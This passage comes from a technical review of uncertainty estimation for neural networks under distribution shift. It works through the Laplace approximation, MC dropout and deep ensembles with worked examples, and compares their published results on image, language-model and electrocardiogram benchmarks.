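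The last-layer version fixes all earlier weights at their trained values and puts the Gaussian only on the final layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, timed predictions on the CIFAR-10 test images. The ordinary network took 1.2 seconds, the last-layer version 1.7 seconds and the Kronecker-factored version covering all layers 151 seconds. Daxberger and colleagues recommend the last-layer version with Kronecker factors as the default, because it needs little computation and usually performs better than adding a Gaussian over all the weights after training. But it doesn't change the features, so an airplane image with the same features as a dog image gets the same uncertainty.

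### Sampling against linearised prediction

The direct way to predict is to draw sets of weights from the Gaussian, run the network with each and average the probabilities. This can work poorly when the Gaussian covers all layers. Alexander Immer and colleagues argued in 2021 that the cause is a mismatch between the curvature and the network. The Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact curvature of a linearised network, whose outputs change in proportion to any change in the weights, but the predictions come from the original network, which is not linear in its weights.

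A network that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, with both weights trained to 1, turns an input of 1 into an output of 1. If the first weight rises to 2 and the second falls to 0, the real output becomes $2 \times 0 = 0$, but the linearised output is still 1 because the linearised effects of +1 and −1 cancel. The Gauss–Newton matrix therefore has no curvature in this direction, and only the prior limits how far the weights can move along it.

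Immer and colleagues therefore suggested also using the linearised network for prediction. Its outputs follow a Gaussian centred on the trained network's outputs, with covariance $J \Sigma J^{\top}$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In the last-layer version, the logits are already linear in the weights, so linearising does not change them.

### Confidence in a two-class network

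With two classes and a Gaussian over the last layer, one formula shows when confidence falls. Let the last-layer weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The logit of an input with features $z$ is then Gaussian, with

$$m = \mu \cdot z , \qquad v = z^{\top} \Sigma z .$$

The prediction is the average of the sigmoid $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ over this Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, so Kristiadi and colleagues use a standard approximation that starts by replacing $\sigma(\ell)$ with $\Phi(\lambda \ell)$. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$ gives the two curves the same slope at zero.

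The new average is easy to calculate. $\Phi(\lambda\ell)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\lambda\ell$, so the average is the probability that the variable minus $\lambda\ell$ is negative. That difference is normal with mean $-\lambda m$ and variance $1+\lambda^2 v$, so the answer is $\Phi(\lambda m/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2 v})$. Converting back to the sigmoid gives

$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right) .$$

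The square root is never below 1, so under this formula the Laplace approximation can lower confidence but never raise it or change the predicted class. MC dropout has no such guarantee. Because confidence also falls on familiar inputs, the Laplace approximation responds usefully to shift only if $v$ is larger on unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the last layer has two features and trained weights of (1, 0). The training inputs used only the first feature. As in the earlier example, the first weight has a variance of 0.01 and the second has a variance of 1.

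| Features | Logit mean | Logit variance | Confidence of the single network | Confidence with Laplace | Total uncertainty with Laplace (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), familiar | 4 | 0.16 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.143 |
| (4, 3), new direction | 4 | 9.16 | 0.982 | 0.866 | 0.568 |
| (12, 0), further in the old direction | 12 | 1.44 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 | 0.001 |

The input at (4, 3) gets far more uncertainty than the input at (12, 0), even though it is only 3 units from the familiar input and (12, 0) is 8 units away. In the single network, the second feature has no effect because its weight is zero. The training data did not constrain that weight, so its variance is large.

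The example also shows that the last-layer version will miss shifts that strengthen the familiar features, as in the tripled photograph of the dog, because such inputs move along a direction with little variance. Blur that weakens those features lowers $m$ and raises uncertainty, but it would also do so in a single network.

### What the theorem about distant inputs proves

Hein and colleagues had proved that an ordinary ReLU network becomes completely confident as almost any input grows. Kristiadi and colleagues show that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in two-class networks. For the last-layer version, confidence under the formula satisfies

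$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \mathrm{conf}(\alpha x) \;\le\; \sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\sqrt{\pi \lambda_{\min}/8}}\right) ,$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the variance of the Gaussian in its narrowest direction. Far from the data, $m$ grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and $v$ in proportion to $\alpha^2$. The ratio in the formula therefore settles at a constant instead of growing without limit. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all layers.

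A limit below 1 can still be very close to 1. In the example, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 0.01$, so the bound is 0.9999999. The training data constrain the narrowest direction most, so more data generally makes the guarantee weaker.

The theorem also does not imply that uncertainty rises with distance. In a network without biases, multiplying an input by a number multiplies its features by the same number, so moving (4, 3) outwards raises confidence from 0.866 towards a limit of 0.892. Biases can reverse this. When Kristiadi and colleagues scaled up test images in two-class problems, confidence fell to near one-half.

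They also tested networks with more classes, which the theorem doesn't cover, on images of random noise multiplied by 2,000. The last-layer version trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 17.4% on the noise and separated it perfectly from real photographs. The one trained on handwritten digits was still 99.9% confident on the noise, and its confidence was usually higher there than on real digits (AUROC 0.096). A Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers reduced the digit network's confidence on the noise to 55.6%.

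### Prior precision

The prior alone determines the uncertainty in a direction that the training data does not constrain. The next table uses the trained weights and the data curvature of 99 from the example but varies $\tau$.

| Prior precision $\tau$ | Confidence at (4, 0) | Confidence at (4, 3) | Logit variance at (4, 0) | Logit variance at (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.980 | 0.660 | 0.161 | 90.2 |
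| 1 | 0.980 | 0.866 | 0.160 | 9.16 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.147 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.080 | 0.170 |

Across the four settings, confidence on the familiar input hardly changes, while confidence on the new input ranges from 0.660 to 0.980. The settings would therefore look alike in internal validation, although they would behave very differently under shift.

In the bottom row, where the Gaussian is narrow, the averaged prediction is almost the same as a single network's for both inputs, so someone monitoring total uncertainty would see almost no effect from the Laplace approximation. Yet the logit variance is twice as high for the new input, and the standard deviation of the probability is about 0.008, compared with 0.005 for the other input. Values this small can still rank inputs, so variance can have a high AUROC even when the probabilities barely respond to shift.

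Developers often choose $\tau$ after training, separately from the penalty they trained with. They can pick the value that maximises the probability of the correct labels on validation data. MacKay's method instead picks the value that makes the training labels most probable when averaged over the whole prior. This needs no validation data, but an unused direction like the second feature doesn't affect the choice, because it contributes the same amount whatever $\tau$ is. Both methods set $\tau$ from the directions that the data do use, and this shared value then determines the uncertainty in the unused directions.

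Kristiadi and colleagues choose $\tau$ to give high probabilities to the correct labels on familiar images and high entropy on images of random noise. They include the noise because validation data lies close to the training data. This tunes the uncertainty for one kind of unfamiliar input, and the result may not suit scans from another hospital. Their tests on scaled-up noise are also easier than they look, because $\tau$ was chosen using noise.

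They warn that simply making $\tau$ as small as possible would also lower confidence on familiar data. This drop was already large in some of their tests. With the last-layer version, average confidence on a two-class set of handwritten digits fell from 0.999 to 0.794. The new probabilities were badly underconfident on familiar digits unless the original network was far less accurate than its confidence implied.

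### Tests on unfamiliar images

Lower confidence on unfamiliar images doesn't necessarily make them easier to separate from familiar ones. Daxberger and colleagues averaged results over several unfamiliar datasets for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last-layer Laplace variant they had found most robust reduced average confidence on those datasets from the single network's 0.761 to 0.557, but its AUROC for separating unfamiliar from familiar images was 0.924, against 0.921 for the single network. A deep ensemble reduced confidence less, to 0.654, but reached an AUROC of 0.940. Most of the Laplace variant's extra uncertainty evidently did not help tell the two groups apart. The variant improved calibration on corrupted photographs but made it slightly worse on familiar ones.

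They also tested the Laplace approximation on five datasets with real-world shifts, including tissue slides from different hospitals. It was much better calibrated than a single network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling and ensembles. Temperature scaling softens every prediction by the same factor, so matching its calibration doesn't show that the Laplace approximation responded to the unfamiliar inputs in particular.

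Villecroze, Wang and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *Last Layer Empirical Bayes*, measured calibration and ranking separately. They summed the variances of the class probabilities and tested how well the total separated familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, last-layer Laplace | AUROC, ensemble of five | ECE of Laplace on familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
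| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The Laplace approximation ranked images better than dropout in all four tests and beat the ensemble in one, although it needed only one trained network. However, its probabilities were poorly calibrated. The digit classifier was 98% accurate but had an ECE of 0.75, so its average confidence was only about 0.23. A uniform guess over the ten classes would have a confidence of 0.10. The ordinary networks had an ECE of at most 0.05.

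The Gaussians in these tests were probably far too wide, the opposite of the fault in the bottom row of the prior-precision table. A higher prior precision would bring the probabilities closer to the ordinary network's, but it could also change the ranking. Combining five Laplace networks did not solve the problem, as ECE remained between 0.67 and 0.76. The AUROCs were within 0.03 of a plain ensemble's.

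### Polyp images from other hospitals

Villecroze and colleagues tested only shifts to new classes. Dehghani, Thijssen and colleagues (*Evaluating Confidence Calibration in Endoscopic Diagnosis Models*, 2024) tested the last-layer version on images of known classes from other sources. Their networks classified images of bowel polyps as benign or pre-malignant. They used one dataset from six Dutch hospitals with several imaging modes and another from eight Dutch hospitals with a single mode. They trained a network on each dataset and tested it on both.

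The published results across datasets must contain a mistake. Temperature scaling can't change the AUROC of a two-class classifier, because it preserves the order of the predictions. But the AUROC for separating the two kinds of polyp is 0.80 for the ordinary network and 0.75 after temperature scaling in one direction, and 0.75 and 0.80 in the other. The ordinary network's results for the two directions were almost certainly swapped, so the ECE values below switch them back.

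| Training data | Test data | ECE, single network | ECE, last-layer Laplace | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six hospitals | Same | 0.109 | 0.102 | 0.092 |
| Eight hospitals | Same | 0.104 | 0.098 | 0.083 |
| Six hospitals | Eight hospitals | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.101 |
| Eight hospitals | Six hospitals | 0.087 | 0.079 | 0.092 |

The Laplace approximation lowered ECE by 0.003 and 0.008 across datasets, similar to the small reductions within datasets. Taken as printed, the results would instead show a large improvement in one direction (from 0.119 to 0.079) and a clear deterioration in the other (from 0.087 to 0.116). Dehghani and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation and temperature scaling improve calibration across datasets, but that seems too favourable for such small gains. They didn't report entropy or variance, so we can't tell whether uncertainty rose on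 images from the other hospitals.

### Language models

A Gaussian over all the weights of a large language model would take too much computation, so Laplace-LoRA puts one over only the small matrices that LoRA adds and trains. In *Evidential Transformation Network*, Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) compared Laplace-LoRA with dropout, ensembles and their own method on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice questions from RACE, a reading-comprehension test, and used questions on mathematics, computer science and health as the unfamiliar data.

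The score was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 when the model is more confident on every familiar question than on any unfamiliar one. Laplace-LoRA scored 0.252, compared with 0.960 for the ordinary fine-tuned model, 0.966 for dropout and 0.943 for an ensemble. Laplace-LoRA did just as badly after fine-tuning on a second question set, scoring 0.247 against 0.898 for the ordinary model.

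Another result from the same experiment casts doubt on these figures. Chun and colleagues also scored how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones on RACE itself. Laplace-LoRA scored 0.650 with an accuracy of 88.7%. At that accuracy, even the worst possible ranking, with every wrong answer above every right one, would score about 0.72, so the score and the accuracy can't both describe the same predictions.

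Their ImageNet test has the same problem. The Laplace approximation scored 0.0013 there with an accuracy of 69.8%, even though the worst possible score was 0.48. Random guesses among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score about 0.001. On the same images, its mutual information separated familiar photographs from sketches and other unusual pictures better than any rival method did. A fault in the implementation or the scoring seems more likely than a method failing this completely at one task and coming first at the other. The language-model results are therefore weak evidence that Laplace-LoRA fails under shift, and no evidence that it works.

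### Would an exact posterior do better?

The Gaussian approximation may not be the only cause of these failures. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that even the exact posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model that allows only two functions, which give different answers for every input. Once the data rule out one function, no epistemic uncertainty remains, however far an input is from the data. Uncertainty remains at an input only if the prior allows several functions that fit the training data but differ at that input.

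Real networks can represent many more functions, but their design still determines which ones the prior favours. An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior is equivalent to a Gaussian process, whose exact posterior has a formula. The variance at a new input $x_*$ is

$$k(x_*,x_*) - k(x_*,X)\,[K + s^2 I]^{-1}\,k(X,x_*) ,$$

where $X$ holds the training inputs, $K$ their covariances, $s^2$ the noise variance and $k$ the covariance that the prior assigns to a pair of inputs. The first term is the uncertainty before training and the second is what the data remove.

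Suppose a model has one training input $x$, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. With the common RBF covariance, which fades with distance, the observation removes 99% of the variance at $x$ and almost none far away. The covariance of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases depends instead on the angle between two inputs. The same observation then removes 99% of the variance at both $x$ and $10x$, but only about 10% at an input at right angles to $x$. The worked Laplace example shows this pattern too, so an exact posterior can have the same weakness.

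D'Angelo and Henning computed exact posteriors for several infinitely wide networks on a dataset with two clusters. For common designs, the uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay, and finite networks gave consistent results. But Foong and colleagues found that near-exact inference was less certain between two clusters than at them, so the exact posterior can respond to a gap in the data, depending on the network and the prior.

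One remedy is to use a network whose covariance fades with distance, such as a radial basis function network or one with cosine activations. Another is to choose a prior over the weights that produces functions with the desired uncertainty. According to D'Angelo and Henning, developers can currently do this only for a part of the input space that they specify in advance, and unfamiliar inputs may lie outside it. They also argue that generalising well conflicts with being uncertain on unfamiliar inputs, because if covariance fades with distance, what the network learned stops applying to distant inputs, including those it could have classified correctly.

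### When averaging over the posterior lowers accuracy

A more accurate approximation of the posterior can make predictions worse under shift. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) sampled the weights of a ResNet-20 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that approximates the posterior closely. On unmodified CIFAR-10 photographs, predictions averaged over the sampled weights were over 5 percentage points more accurate than those of an ordinary network. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, their accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

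Izmailov and colleagues explain this with handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. A black pixel has a value of zero, so the weights attached to it never affect the training loss. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes those weights to zero. Their posterior is the same as their prior, so each sample from the posterior gives them random values. If noise brightens the corners at test time, it has no effect on the ordinary network, but every sampled network multiplies it by random weights. With 100 such pixels at a brightness of 0.5 and weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, this adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input of each unit in the first layer.

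Black pixels are the simplest case, but the same thing happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs, such as two neighbouring pixels that always have the same value, because the data then don't determine some combination of the weights. Izmailov and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on house numbers, where the networks' averaged predictions were almost 20 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary network's. But when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on photographs from another collection, their averaged predictions were more accurate than an ordinary network's, though less accurate than an ensemble's.

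Priors with heavier tails did not fix the problem. Izmailov and colleagues propose one prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions that the training inputs never use, and another that restricts the sum of the weights to protect against corruptions that change the average brightness. Both improved accuracy under shift. But low variance in unused directions also removes the source of the extra uncertainty at (4, 3), so the first prior may make a network more accurate on shifted data but less able to signal the shift.

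The last-layer Laplace approximation avoids the loss of accuracy because its first-layer weights stay at their trained values. For the same reason, noise in pixels that were always black changes neither its features nor its uncertainty. In a linearised Gaussian over all layers, the weights attached to those pixels keep their prior variance, so $v$ rises when noise brightens the pixels, while the mean logit stays the same. In a two-class problem, the predicted class would not change, and if the rest of the image were intact, the network would become less certain about predictions that were still right.

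## All three methods on electrocardiograms from three sources

Electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from another hospital differ from the training data in several ways at once, so theory alone can't predict how much each method's uncertainty will rise on them. *Evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods in multi-label classification* (Barandas, Famiglini and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods on ECGs from China, the United States and Germany, using the same network design for each method.

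### Design of the comparison

Barandas and colleagues trained on CPSC, a Chinese collection of 6,871 recordings, and kept 687 of these for internal validation. For external validation they used 4,301 recordings from G12EC, a collection from Atlanta, and the 20,214 recordings in PTB-XL, a German collection. They chose the nine labels that all three sources share: normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, three kinds of conduction block, two kinds of extra heartbeat, and two changes in the ST segment of the signal.

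A patient can have several of these conditions, so the network outputs a separate probability for each of the nine labels. Barandas and colleagues calculated the uncertainty for each label and added the nine values. The network can also predict that none of the labels applies, which a softmax classifier cannot do. Low uncertainty on an unseen diagnosis can therefore be justified for the nine labels, although the network still does not report the patient's actual condition.

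The deep ensemble had 15 networks. MC dropout made 15 passes through one trained network, and the Laplace approximation drew 15 sets of weights around the same network. Barandas and colleagues also tested an ensemble of 15 networks trained on bootstrap samples. They don't report the prior precision for the Laplace approximation, which can change how the method behaves on unfamiliar data without affecting its internal validation results.

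They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of detected conditions that are real with the share of real conditions that the network detects. All methods had an F1 between 0.826 and 0.856 on the home data and between 0.699 and 0.736 on G12EC. Every method lost a similar amount, so differences in accuracy are unlikely to be the main cause of differences in their uncertainty.

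### A mismatch in the "normal" label

On PTB-XL, F1 fell further, to between 0.516 and 0.568, and part of this drop came from the labels. Barandas and colleagues noticed the problem with the labels when they measured how much the network's features differed between the training data and each test set. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average movement that turns one set of values into another. For example, if every value in a set rises by 2, the distance is 2.

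They calculated this distance separately for each diagnosis. Diagnoses with a larger distance had a larger drop in performance, with a correlation of −0.92 between distance and change in performance. Performance was poor for the two ST changes and for the normal label in PTB-XL, though the normal label was much less of a problem in G12EC.

PTB-XL originally had separate labels for "normal ECG" and "sinus rhythm". Sinus rhythm only means that each heartbeat starts in the heart's natural pacemaker, and a heart in sinus rhythm can have other abnormalities. The organisers of a 2020 competition merged the two labels into "normal sinus rhythm". In the Chinese data, that label covered only recordings originally marked normal. A network trained on the Chinese data could therefore correctly classify a PTB-XL recording as abnormal and still be marked wrong.

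Barandas and colleagues then removed the PTB-XL recordings in the normal class that lacked the original "normal" label. This raised the ensemble's F1 from 0.559 to 0.699, close to its 0.736 on G12EC. They used the reduced set for the rest of their external validation. Its size is unclear, because they give 3,932 recordings for the subset with the normal label and 8,544 for the one without it, and wrongly state that the sum exceeds the size of PTB-XL.

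The mismatch is an example of concept shift, which uncertainty estimates can't detect. The distance showed it because Barandas and colleagues had first grouped the recordings by label. A hospital with unlabelled recordings could not repeat that check.

About half the external recordings also had a diagnosis outside the nine labels, and most of the others were normal. The external validation therefore combines a change of hospital with new conditions and different class proportions.

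### Calibration at home and elsewhere

The expected calibration errors differ more between methods than the F1 scores do.

| Method | ECE, home (CPSC) | ECE, G12EC | ECE, PTB-XL (reduced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.047 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| MC dropout | 0.057 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.048 | 0.120 | 0.115 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.045 |

The single network's ECE was about two and a half times as high on external data as on internal data. It was overconfident on all three datasets, so its uncertainty did not rise enough to match the fall in accuracy.

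The Laplace approximation's ECE was within 0.001 of the single network's everywhere, and its F1 scores were nearly identical on external data. Its Gaussian was most likely too narrow to change the averaged probabilities, as in the earlier example with a high prior precision. If so, the result doesn't show what the method could achieve with a wider Gaussian.

MC dropout was the only method in the table whose ECE fell under shift, but its uncertainty may still have risen less than its accuracy fell. Suppose a classifier has 95% accuracy and 89% average confidence on familiar data, then 80% accuracy and 84% average confidence under shift. Accuracy drops by 15 points and confidence by only 5, yet the gap between them shrinks from 6 points to 4 because the classifier was underconfident to begin with. Something similar may have happened here, since averaging over dropout passes usually lowers confidence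 on familiar recordings too. A signed ECE would show whether MC dropout went from underconfident to overconfident in the same way.

The deep ensemble had the lowest ECE on data from the training source and on G12EC, and a slightly higher ECE than dropout on PTB-XL. Its ECE rose on both external datasets, but the higher of the two values, 0.045, was still below the single network's ECE on data from the training source. Disagreement between the members probably lowered the ensemble's confidence where the single network was overconfident. The bootstrap ensemble had a somewhat higher ECE than the deep ensemble on every dataset (0.045, 0.048 and 0.062).

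Small differences in the table are weak evidence because Barandas and colleagues give no error bars. They also don't explain how they combined nine labels into one ECE. Recordings in the Chinese data have 1.07 labels on average, so about eight of the nine labels don't apply to a typical recording. If every prediction counts equally, the many easy negatives could hide poor calibration on the predictions that matter to a patient.

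### Unseen diagnoses

To test the response to new classes, Barandas and colleagues took 2,214 PTB-XL recordings with myocardial infarction (a heart attack) and 1,553 with hypertrophy or enlargement of a heart chamber. They excluded any recording that also had one of the nine known labels. They compared these recordings with the home test set. Each cell gives the AUROC for infarction, then for hypertrophy.

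| Method | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.767 / 0.703 | – | – | – |
| MC dropout | 0.767 / 0.717 | 0.773 / 0.719 | 0.450 / 0.529 | 0.645 / 0.648 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.767 / 0.704 | 0.767 / 0.704 | 0.710 / 0.730 | 0.742 / 0.727 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.794 / 0.764 | 0.787 / 0.740 | 0.751 / 0.787 | 0.778 / 0.790 |

Total uncertainty separated unseen diagnoses from home recordings moderately well with every method, including the single network. Dropout and the Laplace approximation improved on the single network's entropy by at most 0.014, so most of the rise in their total uncertainty would have occurred without them.

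When recordings were ranked by MC dropout's mutual information, infarctions came slightly below home recordings and hypertrophy only slightly above them. Someone monitoring only this measure of epistemic uncertainty would have had almost no warning of the shift, although total uncertainty had risen.

The variance of the same 15 passes gave an AUROC of about 0.65, which may seem contradictory because both quantities measure disagreement. They weigh it differently. For one yes-or-no label with a small variance $V$ and average probability $\bar p$,

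$$I \approx \frac{V}{2\ln 2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)} .$$

The denominator is largest at $\bar p = 0.5$, so the same variance produces less mutual information when $\bar p$ is near 0.5. The next table shows what happens if an unseen diagnosis halves every activation, with dropout applied to the last layer as in the earlier example.

| Activations | Logit (mean ± standard deviation) | Total (bits) | Standard deviation of probability | Mutual information (bits) |
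|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 ± 0.30 | 0.283 | 0.014 | 0.0030 |
| Halved | 1.5 ± 0.15 | 0.688 | 0.022 | 0.0024 |

Total uncertainty more than doubles and the spread of the probability rises, but mutual information falls (it rose in the earlier example, which started from a logit of 4). These changes match the order of dropout's AUROCs, which are highest for total uncertainty, then variance, then mutual information. Barandas and colleagues did not publish the activations, so weaker features are only a plausible cause.

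The Laplace approximation's total uncertainty ranked recordings almost exactly as the single network's entropy did, but its mutual information and variance still gave AUROCs between 0.710 and 0.742. A narrow Gaussian would explain both results, as in the earlier example with a prior precision of 100. The variation ratio, which is the share of the 15 predictions that disagree with the majority answer, supports this explanation. Its AUROC was only about 0.57 for both diagnoses, as would happen if the samples rarely changed an answer and left most recordings tied at zero.

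For infarction, the Laplace approximation's epistemic measures did worse than the single network's entropy. For hypertrophy they did slightly better, with mutual information scoring 0.730 against 0.703 for the entropy. The Laplace approximation therefore added some information about one unseen diagnosis, but only through its epistemic measures.

**Deep ensemble.** The ensemble's total uncertainty had the highest AUROCs of the three methods. For infarction, average entropy reached 0.787 and total uncertainty 0.794, so nearly all the separation came from the members' individual uncertainty, in line with Abe and colleagues' results on photographs. For hypertrophy, mutual information, which measures the members' disagreement, reached 0.787 and average entropy 0.740. The disagreement therefore carried information that the members' individual uncertainty lacked, perhaps because they had learned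 different features of the signal.

The bootstrap ensemble did about as well, with its mutual information scoring 0.764 and 0.794, even though its calibration was worse. Dedicated detectors based on the single network's features did much worse. For example, the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from those of the training data, scored 0.614 and 0.569.

### Finding errors at other hospitals

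Barandas and colleagues plotted uncertainty distributions across the sources only for the deep ensemble. Every uncertainty measure was higher on the external data than on the internal data. For dropout and the Laplace approximation, the published results don't show directly whether average uncertainty rose on electrocardiograms from other hospitals with diagnoses included in the training data.

They also compared the ensemble's average uncertainty on recordings it classified wrongly and correctly, counting a recording as correct only if all its labels were right. For total uncertainty, the difference was 1.34 standard deviations on internal data, 0.98 on G12EC and 0.76 on PTB-XL. For variance, it was 1.25, 1.06 and 0.88. Variance therefore separated errors better than total uncertainty on both external sources, but not on internal data. Across all methods, epistemic measures ranked errors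 better than aleatoric ones in external validation, and maximum probability ranked them best on internal data.

A rejection threshold shows whether uncertainty rose enough to protect patients. Barandas and colleagues set the threshold at the ensemble variance that 15% of the training recordings exceeded, and used the same value for every source.

| Test data | Rejected | F1, all recordings | F1, accepted recordings | Share of wrong recordings rejected |
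|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (CPSC) | 20.7% | 0.856 | 0.915 | 57.6% |
| G12EC | 38.5% | 0.736 | 0.844 | 66.1% |
| PTB-XL (reduced) | 31.7% | 0.699 | 0.795 | 55.4% |

The rejection rate was already above 15% on the home test set, probably because the networks agree more on recordings they were trained on. Compared with the home test set, the rate nearly doubled on G12EC and rose by half on PTB-XL. The ensemble clearly became less certain on both, and rejecting its least certain predictions improved the scores at every source.

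But the threshold did not maintain performance. On G12EC, the system withheld more than a third of its predictions, yet its F1 on the accepted recordings was 0.844, below the 0.856 it achieved on the home data without withholding any. On PTB-XL, it withheld more predictions than on the home data but caught a slightly smaller share of its errors. Going by the published rates, the system was wrong on roughly 11% of accepted recordings in the home data, 19% in G12EC and 25% in PTB-XL.

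The same threshold rejected 63.4% of the infarctions and 66.6% of the hypertrophy cases. About one in three patients with an unseen diagnosis would therefore have received an automatic result. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also send more familiar cases to doctors.

High uncertainty was also useful for choosing recordings to label. Barandas and colleagues retrained the ensemble with batches of 400 recordings from an external source, and its performance improved faster when they chose the most uncertain recordings than when they chose at random. After about 2,000 new recordings, the ensemble performed similarly to how it had in internal validation. Training on a second source that wasn't the target helped much less. Adding PTB-XL to the Chinese training data raised F1 on G12EC only from 0.736 to 0.741.

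### Separating a new diagnosis from a new source

The AUROCs for unseen diagnoses reflect a change in source as well as in diagnosis. The familiar recordings came from China, but all the infarction and hypertrophy cases came from PTB-XL in Germany. A method could therefore score well by assigning higher uncertainty to German recordings in general. Barandas and colleagues did not repeat the test using German recordings of familiar diagnoses as the comparison group.

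The rejection rates suggest that the ensemble's rejections depended on more than the source of the recordings. It rejected 31.7% of the reduced PTB-XL set but about twice that share of the unseen diagnoses from the same collection. This evidence is indirect, since normal recordings are probably easier to classify and their number affects the rejection rate.

In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by taking all recordings from PTB-XL. They trained classifiers on normal recordings and three of four broad disease groups, then used the fourth group as the unseen diagnosis. They tested MC dropout and deep ensembles but not the Laplace approximation. Like Barandas and colleagues, they summed mutual information over the labels.

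| Unseen group | AUROC, MC dropout | AUROC, deep ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Infarction | 0.706 | 0.692 |
| Hypertrophy | 0.694 | 0.691 |
| Conduction disturbance | 0.683 | 0.685 |
| ST and T-wave changes | 0.740 | 0.732 |

The ensemble's AUROCs for infarction and hypertrophy were lower than the 0.751 and 0.787 that Barandas and colleagues found. We would expect this if the change of country had made their test easier, but it doesn't prove that, because the networks and training data also differed, and the unseen groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' test set could include recordings that also had a familiar diagnosis. Their values are also slightly optimistic, because they picked the best configuration of each method on the test data.

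Dropout did as well as the ensemble here, unlike in Barandas and colleagues' earlier study, where its mutual information was 0.450 and 0.529. That poor result evidently doesn't apply to every dropout network trained on ECGs. Ibrahim and colleagues placed dropout throughout the layers that compute the features and tried rates from 0.3 to 0.5, which may have made the features themselves vary more between passes.

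Ibrahim and colleagues also trained separate detectors that assess a recording before the classifier runs. One, Deep SVDD, learns to map familiar recordings close to a fixed point and measures how far a new recording is from that point. Deep SVDD scored well above both uncertainty methods for hypertrophy (0.779) and conduction disturbance (0.766), but below both for infarction (0.673) and ST and T-wave changes (0.665).

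### A later test on Holter recordings

*Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2026) is the closest later check of all three methods. The researchers built a classifier to detect atrial fibrillation in 10-second segments of Holter recordings, which come from a portable device that patients wear for a day or longer. They trained it on a collection with 84 patients and tested it on held-out patients from that collection and on MIT-BIH-AF, an external set with 23 patients. Each method combined only four predictions, and the Laplace approximation covered only the last layer.

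The accuracies below follow from the sensitivities, specificities and segment counts that Rahman and colleagues report.

| Method | Accuracy, home | Accuracy, external | ECE, home | ECE, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 93.4% | 80.6% | 0.230 | 0.159 |
| MC dropout | 88.0% | 71.2% | 0.095 | 0.149 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.6% | 71.6% | 0.092 | 0.141 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 93.1% | 80.9% | 0.089 | 0.152 |

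All three methods became less well calibrated on the external set. The ensemble again had the lowest external ECE, but only by 0.008. The Laplace approximation's ECE rose most, as it had on the 12-lead recordings. Dropout's calibration did not improve under shift as it had before, which is consistent with the idea that the earlier improvement depended on the direction of dropout's calibration error on the internal data.

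Rahman and colleagues attribute the single network's home ECE of 0.230 to overconfidence, but a classifier with 93.4% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 0.066 on average, since confidence can't exceed 1. If the published values describe the same predictions, most of the 0.230 must come from underconfidence. The network's ECE would then be lower on external data partly because its accuracy fell towards its confidence, which had been too low.

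The ensemble was also much less accurate than the single baseline network at both sources. Averaging rarely lowers accuracy that much, so the ensemble's four members were probably less accurate than the baseline. The differences in ECE therefore reflect differences in training as well as the effect of each method.

Results on the home data were a poor guide to results on the external set. The packed ensemble, which divides one network into several smaller members, had an ECE of 0.007 on the home data but 0.097 on the external set, about 14 times as high. Rahman and colleagues tested rejection thresholds only on the home data and did not report entropy or variance for either source. Their results show that calibration was worse on the external set, but not whether uncertainty was higher there.

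### Damaged recordings

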